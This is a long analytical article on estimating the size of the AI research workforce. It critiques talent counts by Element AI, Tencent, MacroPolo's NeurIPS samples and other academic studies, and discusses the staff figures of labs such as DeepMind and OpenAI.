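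| Role | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Productization | 61% | 292,000 |
| Engineering | 38% | 182,000 |
| Research | 1% | 4,800 |

The figure of 4,800 researchers is approximate. A share reported as 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the number between about 2,400 and 7,200.

The 2020 count of researchers is also far below the 36,524 specialists counted in 2019. Researchers did not leave the field in large numbers between the two counts, so most of those specialists must have been in other categories in 2020, or worked at universities and been left out of a count of talent available to industry. The 2019 total is therefore a poor estimate of industry researchers, even though nearly everyone in it probably had a PhD.

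Most of the 22,400 conference authors were academics, so that total doesn't necessarily contradict the 4,800. Python Programming Learning Circle reports that 77% worked at universities and 23% in industry, which gives about 5,150 industry authors in 2018, well within the range for 2020.

The agreement is weaker after adjusting for the two-year difference. If the number of industry authors had grown by 11% a year, it would have reached about 6,300 by 2020, which is still inside the range. At 19% a year, it would have reached about 7,300, just above the range.

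The two counts also cover different people. A research engineer or intern with one paper counts as an industry author but may not have a research job title, while a scientist at a secretive lab may have the title but no papers. The two groups together would contain between about 5,150 people, if everyone in the smaller group were also in the larger one, and about 9,900, if they had nobody in common. So the counts are compatible, but they don't confirm that there were 4,800 industry researchers.

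The number also depends on what Element AI meant by research. Its announcement of the 2020 report said that few people in the AI industry were doing "fundamental research", which is narrower than finding new methods or results. Someone who invents a new method for a speech-recognition product is an AI researcher, but Element AI might well have classified them as an engineer. If one in twenty of the 182,000 engineers mainly did such work, counting them would add about 9,000 people and nearly triple the total. The 4,800 is therefore best treated as a low estimate.

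### Tencent's 300,000

Tencent's estimate comes from *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (2017), a white paper on global AI talent that Tencent Research Institute wrote with the recruitment app BOSS Zhipin. It put the world's AI researchers and practitioners at about 300,000, with 200,000 in industry and 100,000 at universities. The white paper cites LinkedIn's report from earlier that year but doesn't explain why its own total is less than a sixth of LinkedIn's 1.9 million.

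Most of the university group were students. Tencent Research Institute started from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications, and identified 367 universities with AI research. It estimated that these had more than 6,000 AI scholars and more than 70,000 master's and doctoral students. It listed the remaining 20,000 or so only as "others". The number of scholars is close to Element AI's count of 5,400 publishing experts, although Element AI's count could also include company staff.

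The white paper doesn't show how it reached 200,000 for industry, but its other figures suggest an answer. It counted 2,617 AI start-ups worldwide, and the 1,670 in the United States and China had 117,900 employees, or about 71 each. If start-ups elsewhere were the same size, all 2,617 would have employed about 185,000 people. Adding the white paper's estimates for AI teams at six large technology companies brings the total to at least 190,000.

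If Tencent did the calculation this way, nearly all of its industry total is a count of everyone who worked at an AI start-up, including salespeople, accountants and office managers. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought Tencent had included people with only basic machine-learning skills, or even just software skills. The start-up figures suggest that the definition was looser still. The total also left out most AI staff at ordinary companies such as banks and carmakers, so 200,000 isn't a reliable upper limit on practitioners either.

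The figures for large technology companies are more useful for counting industry researchers. The white paper estimated that Google had 1,500 to 2,500 people in AI research and development, Microsoft and IBM had 1,000 to 1,500 each, and Baidu, Tencent and Facebook had 500 to 1,000 each. These estimates total 5,000 to 8,500 people, a small fraction of the 200,000.

Even these estimates are rough, and some look too high. The Facebook AI teams listed in the white paper add up to 258 people, about half the low end of its estimate for the company. It lists 851 people for IBM Research but says that only 5 of the 12 teams there worked on AI, which would leave about 355 people if the teams were of equal size. It also places the Allen Institute for AI, an independent non-profit research institute, under Microsoft. Other estimates may be too low, because the white paper gives no staff numbers for DeepMind,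 Google's London research lab, or for the AI teams at Apple, Amazon and Intel.

Tencent's other well-known claim was that fewer than 1,000 people in the world could lead the development of AI. South China Morning Post's *China's AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent* described them as people "capable of steering the direction of AI research and development". They weren't all researchers. The white paper profiled 359 people chosen from nearly 1,000 leading figures: 204 academics, 81 founders of leading companies, 50 heads of corporate labs and 24 investors. The academics had to have published more than 30 papers at top AI conferences since 2006, while Tencent ranked the investors partly by how much they had invested in AI companies. The figure of 1,000 was a judgement about influence, and the white paper describes no test for deciding who was influential enough to be counted.

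Tencent Research Institute acknowledged some weaknesses in its estimate. It did the work in about two months, using commercial databases that were not censuses, and filled in missing numbers with the average of neighbouring entries. It consulted a few experts but did not put the findings through a wider review. The 300,000 figure is therefore hard to treat as more than an informed guess. The Verge, in the passage that Slashdot quotes, called Tencent's figures "unavoidably speculative".

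### The two companies' interest in a shortage

Both companies stood to gain if people believed AI talent was scarce. Element AI sold AI software and services to businesses, and IndustryWeek pointed out that these would look more attractive to customers who thought they couldn't hire their own experts. Gagné said he wanted to persuade governments and universities to train more people, and that the shortage was slowing Element AI's growth. Both motives favour a low estimate. Element AI had been selling its business products for about a month when the 2019 report came out.

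Tencent was competing for AI staff, and it used its white paper to ask the Chinese government to expand university programmes, recruit scientists from abroad and support AI companies. BOSS Zhipin was a recruitment company. Tencent was also an investor in Element AI, according to Element AI's announcement of the 2019 report, though it is unclear whether it had invested by the time of the white paper. Tencent and Element AI used very different methods and reached very different totals, so there is no sign that they shared an estimate.

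Tencent's total was almost fourteen times Element AI's figure of 22,064 from two months later because Tencent counted students and whole companies, while Element AI counted recent PhDs with particular words on their profiles. Commercial interest does not explain the difference, since both companies would have benefited from a low number.

The interest in a shortage is easier to see in the claims about demand. Tencent Research Institute wrote that the world needed millions of AI workers and that China alone was short of at least a million. Yet BOSS Zhipin's index of supply and demand in China stood at 0.98 in 2017, where 1 means balance. The white paper lowered this to about 0.6 by excluding jobseekers who fell well short of employers' requirements. The index combines several measures, but if 0.6 is read as a simple ratio, a shortage of a million would mean that China had 2.5 million jobs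 and 1.5 million qualified people, five times the number of AI workers the white paper had counted worldwide.

Element AI disclosed more about the biases in its estimates than most people who quoted its totals did. In 2018 it warned that its data favoured Western, English-language sources and that its method might not work for countries such as China and Japan. In 2019 it added that all the conferences it covered were in English. TechHQ's *There's a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity* and VentureBeat both report that Element AI also acknowledged that counting conference authors could miss independent researchers and people at private labs and think tanks. Missing people at private labs is the most serious of these gaps for a count of industry researchers.

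## Counting authors at research conferences

A research paper names its authors and usually their employers, so a conference's list of papers is a public record of who did research and for whom. A person must be named on a paper to appear in this record, so adding a keyword to a profile is not enough.

MacroPolo, a think tank inside the Paulson Institute in Chicago, ran the best-known studies of this kind before it closed. It used NeurIPS authors from 2018, 2019 and 2022 to find out where leading AI researchers had studied and where they worked.

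### How MacroPolo built its samples

The analyst first chooses a conference. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) used NeurIPS 2018 because many experts considered NeurIPS the top annual AI conference. MacroPolo acknowledged that one conference gives an incomplete picture, and that completing it would require citation counts and other conferences.

The next step is to list the authors and remove duplicates. One person may appear on several papers under slightly different names, which inflates the count. Two people with the same name may also be counted as one, which makes the count too low. NeurIPS (2019) merged duplicate profiles among everyone who submitted a paper that year and counted 15,920 people.

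The slowest step is looking up each person's degrees and current employer. MacroPolo did this for samples rather than for every author. In 2018 it started with 3,824 authors, picked out the 1,087 with Chinese surnames, and researched a random sample of 69. It scaled up the result to estimate that 955 authors came from China. It also looked up all 113 authors with papers chosen for oral presentation, a more select group.

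For the 2019 conference, MacroPolo sampled 675 authors from all countries (Sheehan and Zhuang, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025). Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee recorded where each author had earned an undergraduate degree, where they had gone to graduate school and where they worked (Paulson Institute, *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent*, 2020).

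| Conference | Size | People MacroPolo looked up |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | 3,824 authors | 69 of the 1,087 with Chinese surnames, plus 113 authors of oral presentations |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 1,428 papers, about 5,000 authors | 675 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 2,671 papers | No figure given with the results |

Accounts differ on how MacroPolo drew its 2019 sample. According to *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), a blog post that is also the source of the 5,000-author figure, MacroPolo chose papers at random and looked up everyone who wrote them. *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, a short summary of the study, describes a random selection of authors. Sampling by paper seems more likely because the blog post is more specific. The sampling method affects how accurate the results are.

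MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports its findings for 2022 as percentages, without a sample size. The sample must have been small for some regions, because the whole Middle East accounts for fewer than 35 people in MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*.

Look-ups can also fail more often for some groups than for others. In the 2018 study, MacroPolo excluded some authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions because it could not find where they did their undergraduate degrees. A count could miss company researchers in the same way, since universities usually give their staff a public web page and companies often don't.

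### How large the sampling error is

Sheehan and Zhuang report that 11% of the 2019 sample worked at institutions in China. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error on a share is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share and n is the number of people in the sample. With p = 0.11 and n = 675, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points, so the true share among NeurIPS authors could plausibly be from 8.6% to 13.4%. The sample was a sizeable part of the roughly 5,000 authors, and correcting for this reduces the margin to about 2.2 points.

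The formula assumes that each author's employer is independent of the others'. If MacroPolo sampled by paper, that assumption is wrong, because co-authors enter the sample together and often work in the same place. Such a sample provides less information about the whole conference than the same number of authors picked individually at random.

Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of authors per paper and r measures how alike co-authors are, from 0 if they are no more likely than strangers to work in the same country to 1 if they always do. With four authors per paper and r = 0.5, the variance rises by a factor of 2.5 and the margin from 2.4 to 3.7 points, so the 675 people give only as much precision as 270 independent ones would. With r = 1, the margin would be 4.7 points.

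Sampling by paper also favours prolific authors. The 675 authors would have come from fewer than about 190 papers, or 13% of those accepted. An author with one paper had a 13% chance of entering the sample, while an author with five had about a 50% chance. An analyst can correct for this by giving prolific authors less weight. Without that correction, the results describe something between the average author and the average paper.

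Margins of error widen quickly when an analyst divides a sample into smaller groups. The 2018 study gives a margin of 7.8 points, which is about right for the share of the 69 people who came from China. But its finding that 59% of the Chinese researchers worked at American institutions relies on only about 60 people, so the margin is about 12 points. One MacroPolo result relies on just 14 people, 11 of whom worked for American institutions. MacroPolo gave the share as 78% with a margin of 22 points, a range from 56% to 100%.

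The same problem affects changes over time. In *Regional Dives*, MacroPolo reports that Japan lost 85% of its top AI researchers between 2019 and 2022. If Japan had 2% of the 2019 sample, that would be a drop from about 13 people to 2. MacroPolo did tell readers to keep the small numbers in mind.

Sheehan and Zhuang report that 42% of authors at the 2022 conference worked at American institutions. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives 46.4%, from a newer study. Either sampling error or a different rule for assigning people to countries could account for the gap.

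That newer study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma, formerly of MacroPolo, and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. It covered 10,280 researchers for NeurIPS 2025, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. At that size, the margin of error on an 11% share falls to about 0.6 points if authors are independent. Sampling error is then a minor concern, but a larger sample can't correct any bias in who attends the conference.

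### The "top 20%" label

MacroPolo described its NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, based on the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. That rate is the share of submitted papers that the conference accepts, so it doesn't show where the authors rank among researchers.

If about 5,000 of the 15,920 people who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2019 had one accepted, 31% of submitters succeeded. This is higher than the acceptance rate for papers because a person needs only one accepted paper to be counted as an author. Someone who submits three papers, each with a 21.6% chance of acceptance, has a 52% chance of having at least one accepted. NeurIPS found that 85 people submitted ten or more papers in 2019, and at their average acceptance rate, nearly all of them would have had at least one accepted.

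A more serious problem is that the 20% refers only to NeurIPS submissions. Many AI researchers submitted nothing to NeurIPS that year because they published elsewhere or not at all. An analyst can't identify a group as the top 20% of all researchers without knowing how many researchers there are, and nobody knew that number.

The percentage depends heavily on the comparison group. The 3,824 NeurIPS authors in 2018 equal about 17% of the 22,400 authors whom Element AI counted at 21 conferences that year, so the label looks reasonable. But *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) counts 294,000 people with more than one AI paper between 2000 and 2020, and the 5,000 NeurIPS authors from 2019 equal less than 2% of that group. Both comparisons assume that everyone at NeurIPS ranks above everyone who isn't there.

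Reviewers do not rank papers consistently enough to support that assumption. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 203 of them (23%). Random decisions would have produced disagreement on about 35%. Of the 206 papers the first committee accepted, the second accepted only 99.

Acceptance also varied with an author's position in the field. In 2019, senior area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, had about 35% of their own papers accepted, compared with about 10% for papers none of whose authors had been invited to help with reviewing. More experienced researchers may write better papers. NeurIPS also found a 34% acceptance rate for papers that a reviewer had already seen on arXiv, compared with 17% for papers not posted there, but it could not tell whether the cause was quality or a bias towards well-known authors.

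Finally, NeurIPS was less selective in 2022 than in 2019, although the "top 20%" label stayed the same. It accepted 87% more papers in 2022, because submissions grew by about 58% and the acceptance rate rose. At the 2019 acceptance rate of 21.6%, NeurIPS would have rejected about 420 of the 2,671 papers it accepted in 2022, so some of the people in that year's "top 20%" would not have qualified.

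It is more accurate to call these people "authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS." They are probably stronger researchers on average than those whose papers were rejected, but the data aren't enough to place them in a particular fifth of the world's researchers.

### Why the studies give shares and not a world total

A random sample of NeurIPS authors can show what proportion work in a given country. Multiplying that proportion by the total number of authors gives a headcount for the conference. For example, if 11% of about 5,000 authors worked in China in 2019, the headcount for China is about 550.

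Estimating a world total from this count would require knowing what proportion of all AI researchers had a paper at NeurIPS that year. LinkedIn coverage poses the same problem, and a sample taken inside the conference contains no information about people outside it. The 2019 total would be 25,000 if NeurIPS authors were 20% of the world's AI researchers, and 100,000 if they were 5%.

Counting authors over several years includes people who publish occasionally. MacroPolo's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* gives a total of 15,616 scientists at NeurIPS over ten years, about four times the number of authors in 2018 alone. It doesn't specify whether someone with papers in several years counts once or several times. Even if each person counts once, some would have left research by the end of the decade, so the total isn't a headcount for any particular date.

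The shares may not apply outside NeurIPS either. If companies in one country encourage their staff to publish and companies in another don't, the first country's share of authors will be larger than its share of researchers. The same goes for companies and universities within a country.

### Deciding which authors work in industry

MacroPolo's main percentages combine universities with companies, and its *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020) also includes current graduate students. MacroPolo calculated that losing all international students would remove more than 60% of the students in its American group and nearly 20% of the whole group, so students must have made up as much as a third of it. Multiplying the American share by an estimate of the world's researchers would therefore include several thousand students for every 10,000 researchers.

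Company researchers can be identified by the employers listed on their papers. NeurIPS reported that about 70% of its reviewers and area chairs in 2019 came from academia. If the same share of authors did, about 1,500 of the 5,000 worked elsewhere, mostly for companies. Element AI's data for 21 conferences showed a lower industry share, 23%, which would give 1,150 company researchers.

An employer's name on a paper is imperfect evidence of where someone works. A doctoral student who spends a summer at a company may list that company on the resulting paper but be back at university before it is published. A professor with a part-time company job may list both institutions, or only one. If an analyst counts anyone who lists a company, both people count as industry researchers. If the analyst uses only the first institution listed, the industry total may leave out the professor but include the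 student.

Jurowetzki and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by giving each researcher one institution per year, the one on most of that person's papers. They broke ties by the order in which the paper listed the institutions. A student with three university papers and one from an internship therefore counts as an academic. The rule doesn't help when the internship paper is the student's only paper that year, which must have been common, because the academics in their data averaged about one paper a year.

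Another option is to divide credit for each paper equally among its authors. If one of a paper's four authors works for Google, Google gets a quarter of a paper. Jurowetzki and colleagues cite a count of this kind for NeurIPS 2019, in which Google had 167 papers, nearly 12% of those accepted and more than twice as many as second-placed Stanford University. If Google had the same share of the conference's 5,000 authors, about 580 of its staff had papers there.

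Tencent Research Institute had estimated two years earlier that Google employed 1,500 to 2,500 people in AI research and development. The estimate was rough and included engineers, but the comparison suggests that counting authors at one conference in one year misses most of the AI staff, even at a company known for publishing.

### What happens when researchers move into companies

To measure moves into industry, Jurowetzki and colleagues collected 786,118 papers on machine learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of academic publications. The papers had 1,165,913 authors. The team considered that number implausibly high, partly because only about a quarter of the authors had more than one paper. The count also included people who had only used AI methods in their research.

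They then kept only researchers whose careers they could observe for at least five years and who had still been active in 2015 or later. This left 60,701 people:

| Career in the publication record | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academia only | 54,113 | 89% |
| Industry only | 1,837 | 3% |
| Started in academia, moved to industry | 4,751 | 8% |

In total, 6,588 people had worked mainly for a company in at least one year. This figure can't serve as a headcount of industry researchers because it includes people who later went back to university and leaves out anyone whose publishing career was shorter than five years, a large omission in a fast-growing field. Also, a researcher who joined a company and never published again would still appear under "academia only".

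Academics who worked on deep learning or had more citations were more likely to move to industry, and 25% of the job moves from the five highest-ranked universities were into industry. Fewer researchers moved from industry to academia.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used job histories to follow people even after they stopped publishing. They collected author names from 89 computer-science conferences held between 2000 and 2023 and matched them to online professional profiles from Revelio Labs, the company that also supplied Interface's data. This gave them about 150,000 people with a known degree and at least one job.

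Among those with PhDs, the share working in industry three years after graduation rose from 39% for the class of 2005 to 53% for the class of 2020. The share at six large technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%. Over the same period, the share in tenure-track university jobs, the usual route to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%.

These percentages are far higher than the 11% of researchers whom Jurowetzki and colleagues found in industry at any point, partly because the studies cover different people. Jurowetzki and colleagues included academics from any field who used AI methods, while Miserocchi and colleagues included all of computer science and counted any company job, even if it didn't involve research. Job histories also include people who stop publishing when they join a company, and publication records don't show the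 move.

Miserocchi and colleagues started with almost 900,000 author names and matched only about a sixth of them, or 150,000 people. About 45% of the matched group had lived or worked in the United States, while China accounted for no more than 6%. The results are therefore better evidence about American careers than about careers worldwide.

Miserocchi and colleagues also found that five years after a move, researchers who had joined one of the six companies were publishing about 57% less, relative to those who had taken tenure-track jobs. Their AI papers fell by about 46%, and their papers in other areas of computer science by about 65%. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the move, because researchers may have published more than usual beforehand to get hired.

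A fall of that size would greatly lower a count based on a single year. Suppose that academics publish an average of one paper a year, that company researchers publish 57% fewer, and that both publish at random times. About 63% of the academics would have at least one paper in a given year, but only 35% of the company researchers would. A field divided equally between the two would appear to be 36% industry. If an analyst found 1,000 company authors, the true number of company researchers would be about 2,900.

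Counting authors from five years of papers instead of one would raise the share of company researchers found to 88%, but would also include people who had since changed jobs or left the field.

Authors also change jobs soon after they publish, partly because publication helps them get hired. Miserocchi and colleagues tested this with the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that releases its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020 and compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar backgrounds and review scores. An accepted paper raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

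An author list can become out of date quickly. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who came from China and worked at American institutions. Of the 87 who were still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and 6 were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Many had moved from universities to companies, so a count based on their 2019 papers would have recorded them as academics.

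## What companies disclosed about their staff

A company's own staff figures can include researchers who don't publish papers or keep a LinkedIn profile. They can also cover researchers at labs that publish little, the group that conference counts are most likely to miss. But companies usually disclose their total staff rather than their number of researchers, and many disclose nothing until a law requires it.

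### What each kind of disclosure has to state

The table lists six kinds of disclosure, roughly from most to least reliable.

| Kind of disclosure | What it has to state | Main weakness for counting researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory accounts | In the UK, the average number of employees over the year | Covers only the people whom that legal entity employs |
| Tax filings | For a US nonprofit, everyone employed at any time in the calendar year | Leaves out staff of affiliated companies |
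| Share prospectuses | Important facts about the business, usually including staff numbers | Covers only the few years before a listing |
| Executives' statements | Nothing | Round numbers, given when it suits the executive |
| Press reports | Nothing | Often rely on unnamed insiders |
| Data vendors' estimates | Nothing | Vendors don't publish their methods |

Legal filings come first because a company can face penalties for false statements in them, and outside auditors check the accounts. A prospectus can still be more useful than audited accounts because it often gives a separate headcount for research and development, though that number includes engineers who build products. Two Chinese computer-vision companies filed prospectuses in Hong Kong, Megvii in 2019 and SenseTime in 2021. A Hong Kong prospectus normally covers three financial years, so neither filing covers the whole decade.

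Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, uses a similar ranking in its database of AI companies. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton et al., 2025) rates a specific figure from an official source as "Confident", a credible news report based on insiders as "Likely", and weaker evidence as "Uncertain". Epoch AI warns that companies sometimes make false claims despite the legal risks. It avoids vendors' proprietary databases so that readers can check its sources.

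### DeepMind and OpenAI, year by year

There is more public evidence about staff numbers at DeepMind and OpenAI than at most labs, but each series still has few data points. Every staff figure below is for total staff, with no separate count of researchers or research-and-development staff.

| Year | DeepMind: total staff | DeepMind: staff and related costs | OpenAI: total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
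| 2012 | gap | gap | not yet founded |
| 2013 | gap | gap | not yet founded |
| 2014 | about 100, when Google bought it | gap | not yet founded |
| 2015 | gap | gap | gap (founded in December) |
| 2016 | about 350, in December | £104.7 million | 52, over the whole year |
| 2017 | over 700, in December | £200 million | gap |
| 2018 | gap | £398 million | gap |
| 2019 | 838 on LinkedIn, mid-year | £468 million | gap |
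| 2020 | about 1,000, late in the year | gap | gap |
| 2021 | over 1,000, in the autumn | £969.4 million | gap |
| 2022 | gap | £594.5 million | gap |

British companies normally have to state their average number of employees in their accounts, but DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) gives no such number. It explains that staff at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, are "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies", which charge DeepMind for the cost. The accounts for 2017 didn't give staff numbers either, which Business Insider called relatively unusual.

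The staff numbers in the table therefore come from less formal sources. In December 2017 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Prince Harry in a radio interview that the lab had grown from around 100 people at the time of the acquisition to over 700. Business Insider reported the interview and took the figure of 350 staff for December 2016 from a DeepMind job advert. Hassabis also said that more than 400 of the staff, or roughly 57%, had PhDs, but a PhD doesn't show whether someone's job is research.

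The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* put DeepMind's workforce at around 1,000 people worldwide when the 2019 accounts came out. A year later, ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* gave a figure of over 1,000. These figures are round, but they can be checked against LinkedIn. If DeepMind grew steadily from 700 people in December 2017 to 1,000 in December 2020, it had about 850 in the summer of 2019. eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* found 838 on LinkedIn around then. Either LinkedIn covered nearly everyone at DeepMind, or the number of people missing from it was offset by the number wrongly included.

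Applying the researcher-years formula to each interval between DeepMind's dated headcounts gives a total of roughly 3,600 staff-years from early 2014 to the end of 2020. The number of researcher-years must be lower, because the headcounts include everyone from engineers to office staff.

### Why staff costs can't replace a headcount

DeepMind's accounts report what it spent on staff, but this figure covers more than pay, which makes it hard to estimate headcount by dividing it by a typical cost per person. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* lists payroll, travel, office hardware and software within the 2016 figure, which presumably also includes pay in shares, according to the article.

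The cost per person also rose quickly. DeepMind's staff costs of £200 million for 2017 come to about £286,000 for each of the 700 people it had at the end of that year. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) reports that staff costs nearly doubled in 2018, to £398 million. They reached £468 million in 2019. At the 2017 cost per person, that would imply about 1,640 staff, but DeepMind still had only about 1,000 in 2020.

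The method gives implausible results for 2021 and 2022. At the same cost per person, DeepMind would have had nearly 3,400 staff in 2021 and about 2,100 in 2022, a fall of almost two-fifths in a year. DeepMind attributed the lower spending to a fall in "staff costs including stock based compensation and other related charges", and did not mention a cut in staff numbers. It reported that spending then rose again, to £826.2 million in 2023 and just over £1 billion in 2024. A change in how Alphabet pays people, or in which costs it passes on, can change these totals even if no one joins or leaves.

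The costs and the headcounts may also cover different people, because the accounts are for one British company with no foreign branches, while the figure of 1,000 is worldwide.

### What OpenAI's tax return counted

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it had to file Form 990, the public tax return for American tax-exempt organisations. According to Epoch AI, the 2016 form lists 52 individuals employed during the calendar year. That count would include both someone who left in March and the person who replaced them in April, so OpenAI employed at most 52 people on any one day that year.

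Epoch AI's database labels the figure as a count for the full company, which You and colleagues define as full-time, permanent staff. The form, however, counts everyone the nonprofit employed during the year, including part-time and temporary staff. The mismatch matters little at 52 people, but comparing this figure with a later count of permanent staff on a given date would make growth look slightly too slow. The New York Times also published the figure of 52, but probably took it from the same form, so its report isn't independent confirmation.

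The tax returns stop being useful after 2018, because OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, but spending gives a rough idea of its size at the end of the period. OpenAI expected to spend $89.3 million on staff in 2022, compared with $416.5 million on computing and data, according to a press report cited by You et al. If each person cost between $200,000 and $400,000, the staff budget would pay for about 220 to 450 people. That cost range is an assumption, and DeepMind's accounts show how wrong such assumptions can be. But the result falls between the 52 people of 2016 and the roughly 770 that news organisations reported in November 2023.

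### Research groups inside larger companies

Most AI researchers at large technology companies worked in groups such as Google Brain, Facebook AI Research, Microsoft's AI and Research group and Baidu's AI laboratories. Their parent companies are publicly traded and report total staff, but the totals for Google and Microsoft include data-centre technicians and advertising sales teams. Tencent's white paper estimated ranges for these companies' AI research-and-development staff, such as 1,500 to 2,500 for Google, but only for 2017.

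Headcount estimates also depend heavily on which divisions they include. Tencent gave no number for DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned. Adding DeepMind's 700 people would raise the estimate for Google to between 2,200 and 3,200, but the DeepMind figure is for total staff, so the sum mixes two kinds of count.

Epoch AI warns against directly comparing a division's headcount with a whole company's. It counts only the main AI division at companies such as Google, but all staff at companies such as OpenAI. Many people at OpenAI are in support roles, and Google may count their counterparts outside its AI division. Suppose that each organisation reports 1,000 people, and 300 of OpenAI's are lawyers, recruiters and accountants whose equivalents at Google work in other departments. Google would then have 1,000 people working on AI and OpenAI would have 700.

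The headcount of a company's AI division can also be too low, because people outside the division may do AI research or build AI products. This problem affects the 16 of the database's 51 staff records that refer to a named division. Companies also differ in what they outsource.

Reorganisations also break a headcount series. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, so a series that follows "DeepMind" through that year gains the Google Brain staff without any hiring. The British accounts do not show this change. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) states that the merger had no impact on the operations of the company that files them.

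### Whitfill and Wu's headcounts

Whitfill and Wu needed a headcount for every lab in every year for their study of computing power and research labour. Company disclosures have too many gaps to provide this, so they used PitchBook's estimates, which come roughly once a year. The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. These ranges total 25 lab-years, although the main regressions use 27 observations. Only 17 of the 25 fall in 2022 or earlier, and all but one of those are for DeepMind or OpenAI.

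Because PitchBook gives only total staff, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that the research share stayed constant. If it falls, research staff grow more slowly than the total:

| | Start | Six years later | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 100 | 1,000 | +47% |
| Research share | 80% | 40% | −11% |
| Research staff | 80 | 400 | +31% |

An analyst who assumed a constant share of 80% would report 800 research staff at the end, twice the true number, and growth of 47% a year instead of 31%.

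The assumption is more plausible for the years before 2022 than for those after. According to Quartz, all of DeepMind's revenue in 2016 came from other parts of Alphabet, so it had little need for a sales force. OpenAI's revenue was only $28 million in 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) reports that OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of $13 billion by August 2025, and a company of that size has to employ many people to sell and support its products.

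Job adverts suggest that this change was still under way after the hub opened. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. The mix of staff at each company will have changed more slowly, because adverts cover only the roles it wants to fill.

Such a shift can affect forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asked whether improvements in AI software could keep accelerating without more computing power or more human researchers. One of his two conditions for this is that efficiency, the research output AI gets from each unit of computing power, grows faster than research input. He estimated research input from total staff at AI labs, which he took to be growing by 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold. Efficiency grew by 0.92 log points, so the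 ratio of the two growth rates was 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. If the sales share of OpenAI's whole workforce had risen from 18% to 28% in a year, other staff would have grown by 0.13 log points less than the total. Subtracting this from Tadepalli's 0.86 raises the ratio to 1.26.

In Whitfill and Wu's study, the headcounts also affect the wage data. Their basic equation is:

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

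K is computing power for research, H is the headcount, w is the average wage and r is the price of computing power. The elasticity σ measures how readily labs replace people with computing power as wages rise relative to the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu calculated the wage for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018 by dividing the staff spending in financial statements by the PitchBook headcount. They estimated the other wages from sources such as job adverts and salary websites.

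If PitchBook overstates a lab's staff by 20% in one year, computing power per person and the wage both come out a sixth too low. Random errors of this kind pull the estimate of σ towards 1. Whitfill and Wu's two models gave 2.58 and −0.10, on opposite sides of 1, so random headcount errors would have brought the estimates closer together and can't explain why they disagree.

If the share of staff who are researchers falls and all staff earn similar amounts, the average wage is still correct, but computing power per researcher appears to grow more slowly than it did. Labour became steadily more expensive relative to computing power over these years, so the estimate of σ in the basic model would be too low.

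Whitfill and Wu describe the wage data from financial statements as reliable. For DeepMind this is only partly true, because the 39% fall in staff costs in 2022 would appear as a steep pay cut unless the headcount also fell. They got similar results (2.30 and −0.01) when they repeated the analysis with DeepMind alone, but that test uses the same accounts.

### Where vendors and press reports disagree

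Several companies, including PitchBook, RocketReach and LeadIQ, sell staff estimates. Their methods aren't fully public, but can include collecting LinkedIn profiles, surveying companies and reading the news. For OpenAI, the vendors' estimates roughly matched press reports until the end of 2023. After that they were about twice as high as press reports, reaching around 7,400 people in 2025. Nobody has explained the gap, but Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers.

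One guess is that the vendors count people whom a press report leaves out, such as contractors. Another is that they count people who list OpenAI on a profile without working there. If the vendors rely on LinkedIn, these false matches could have become more common once ChatGPT made the company famous.

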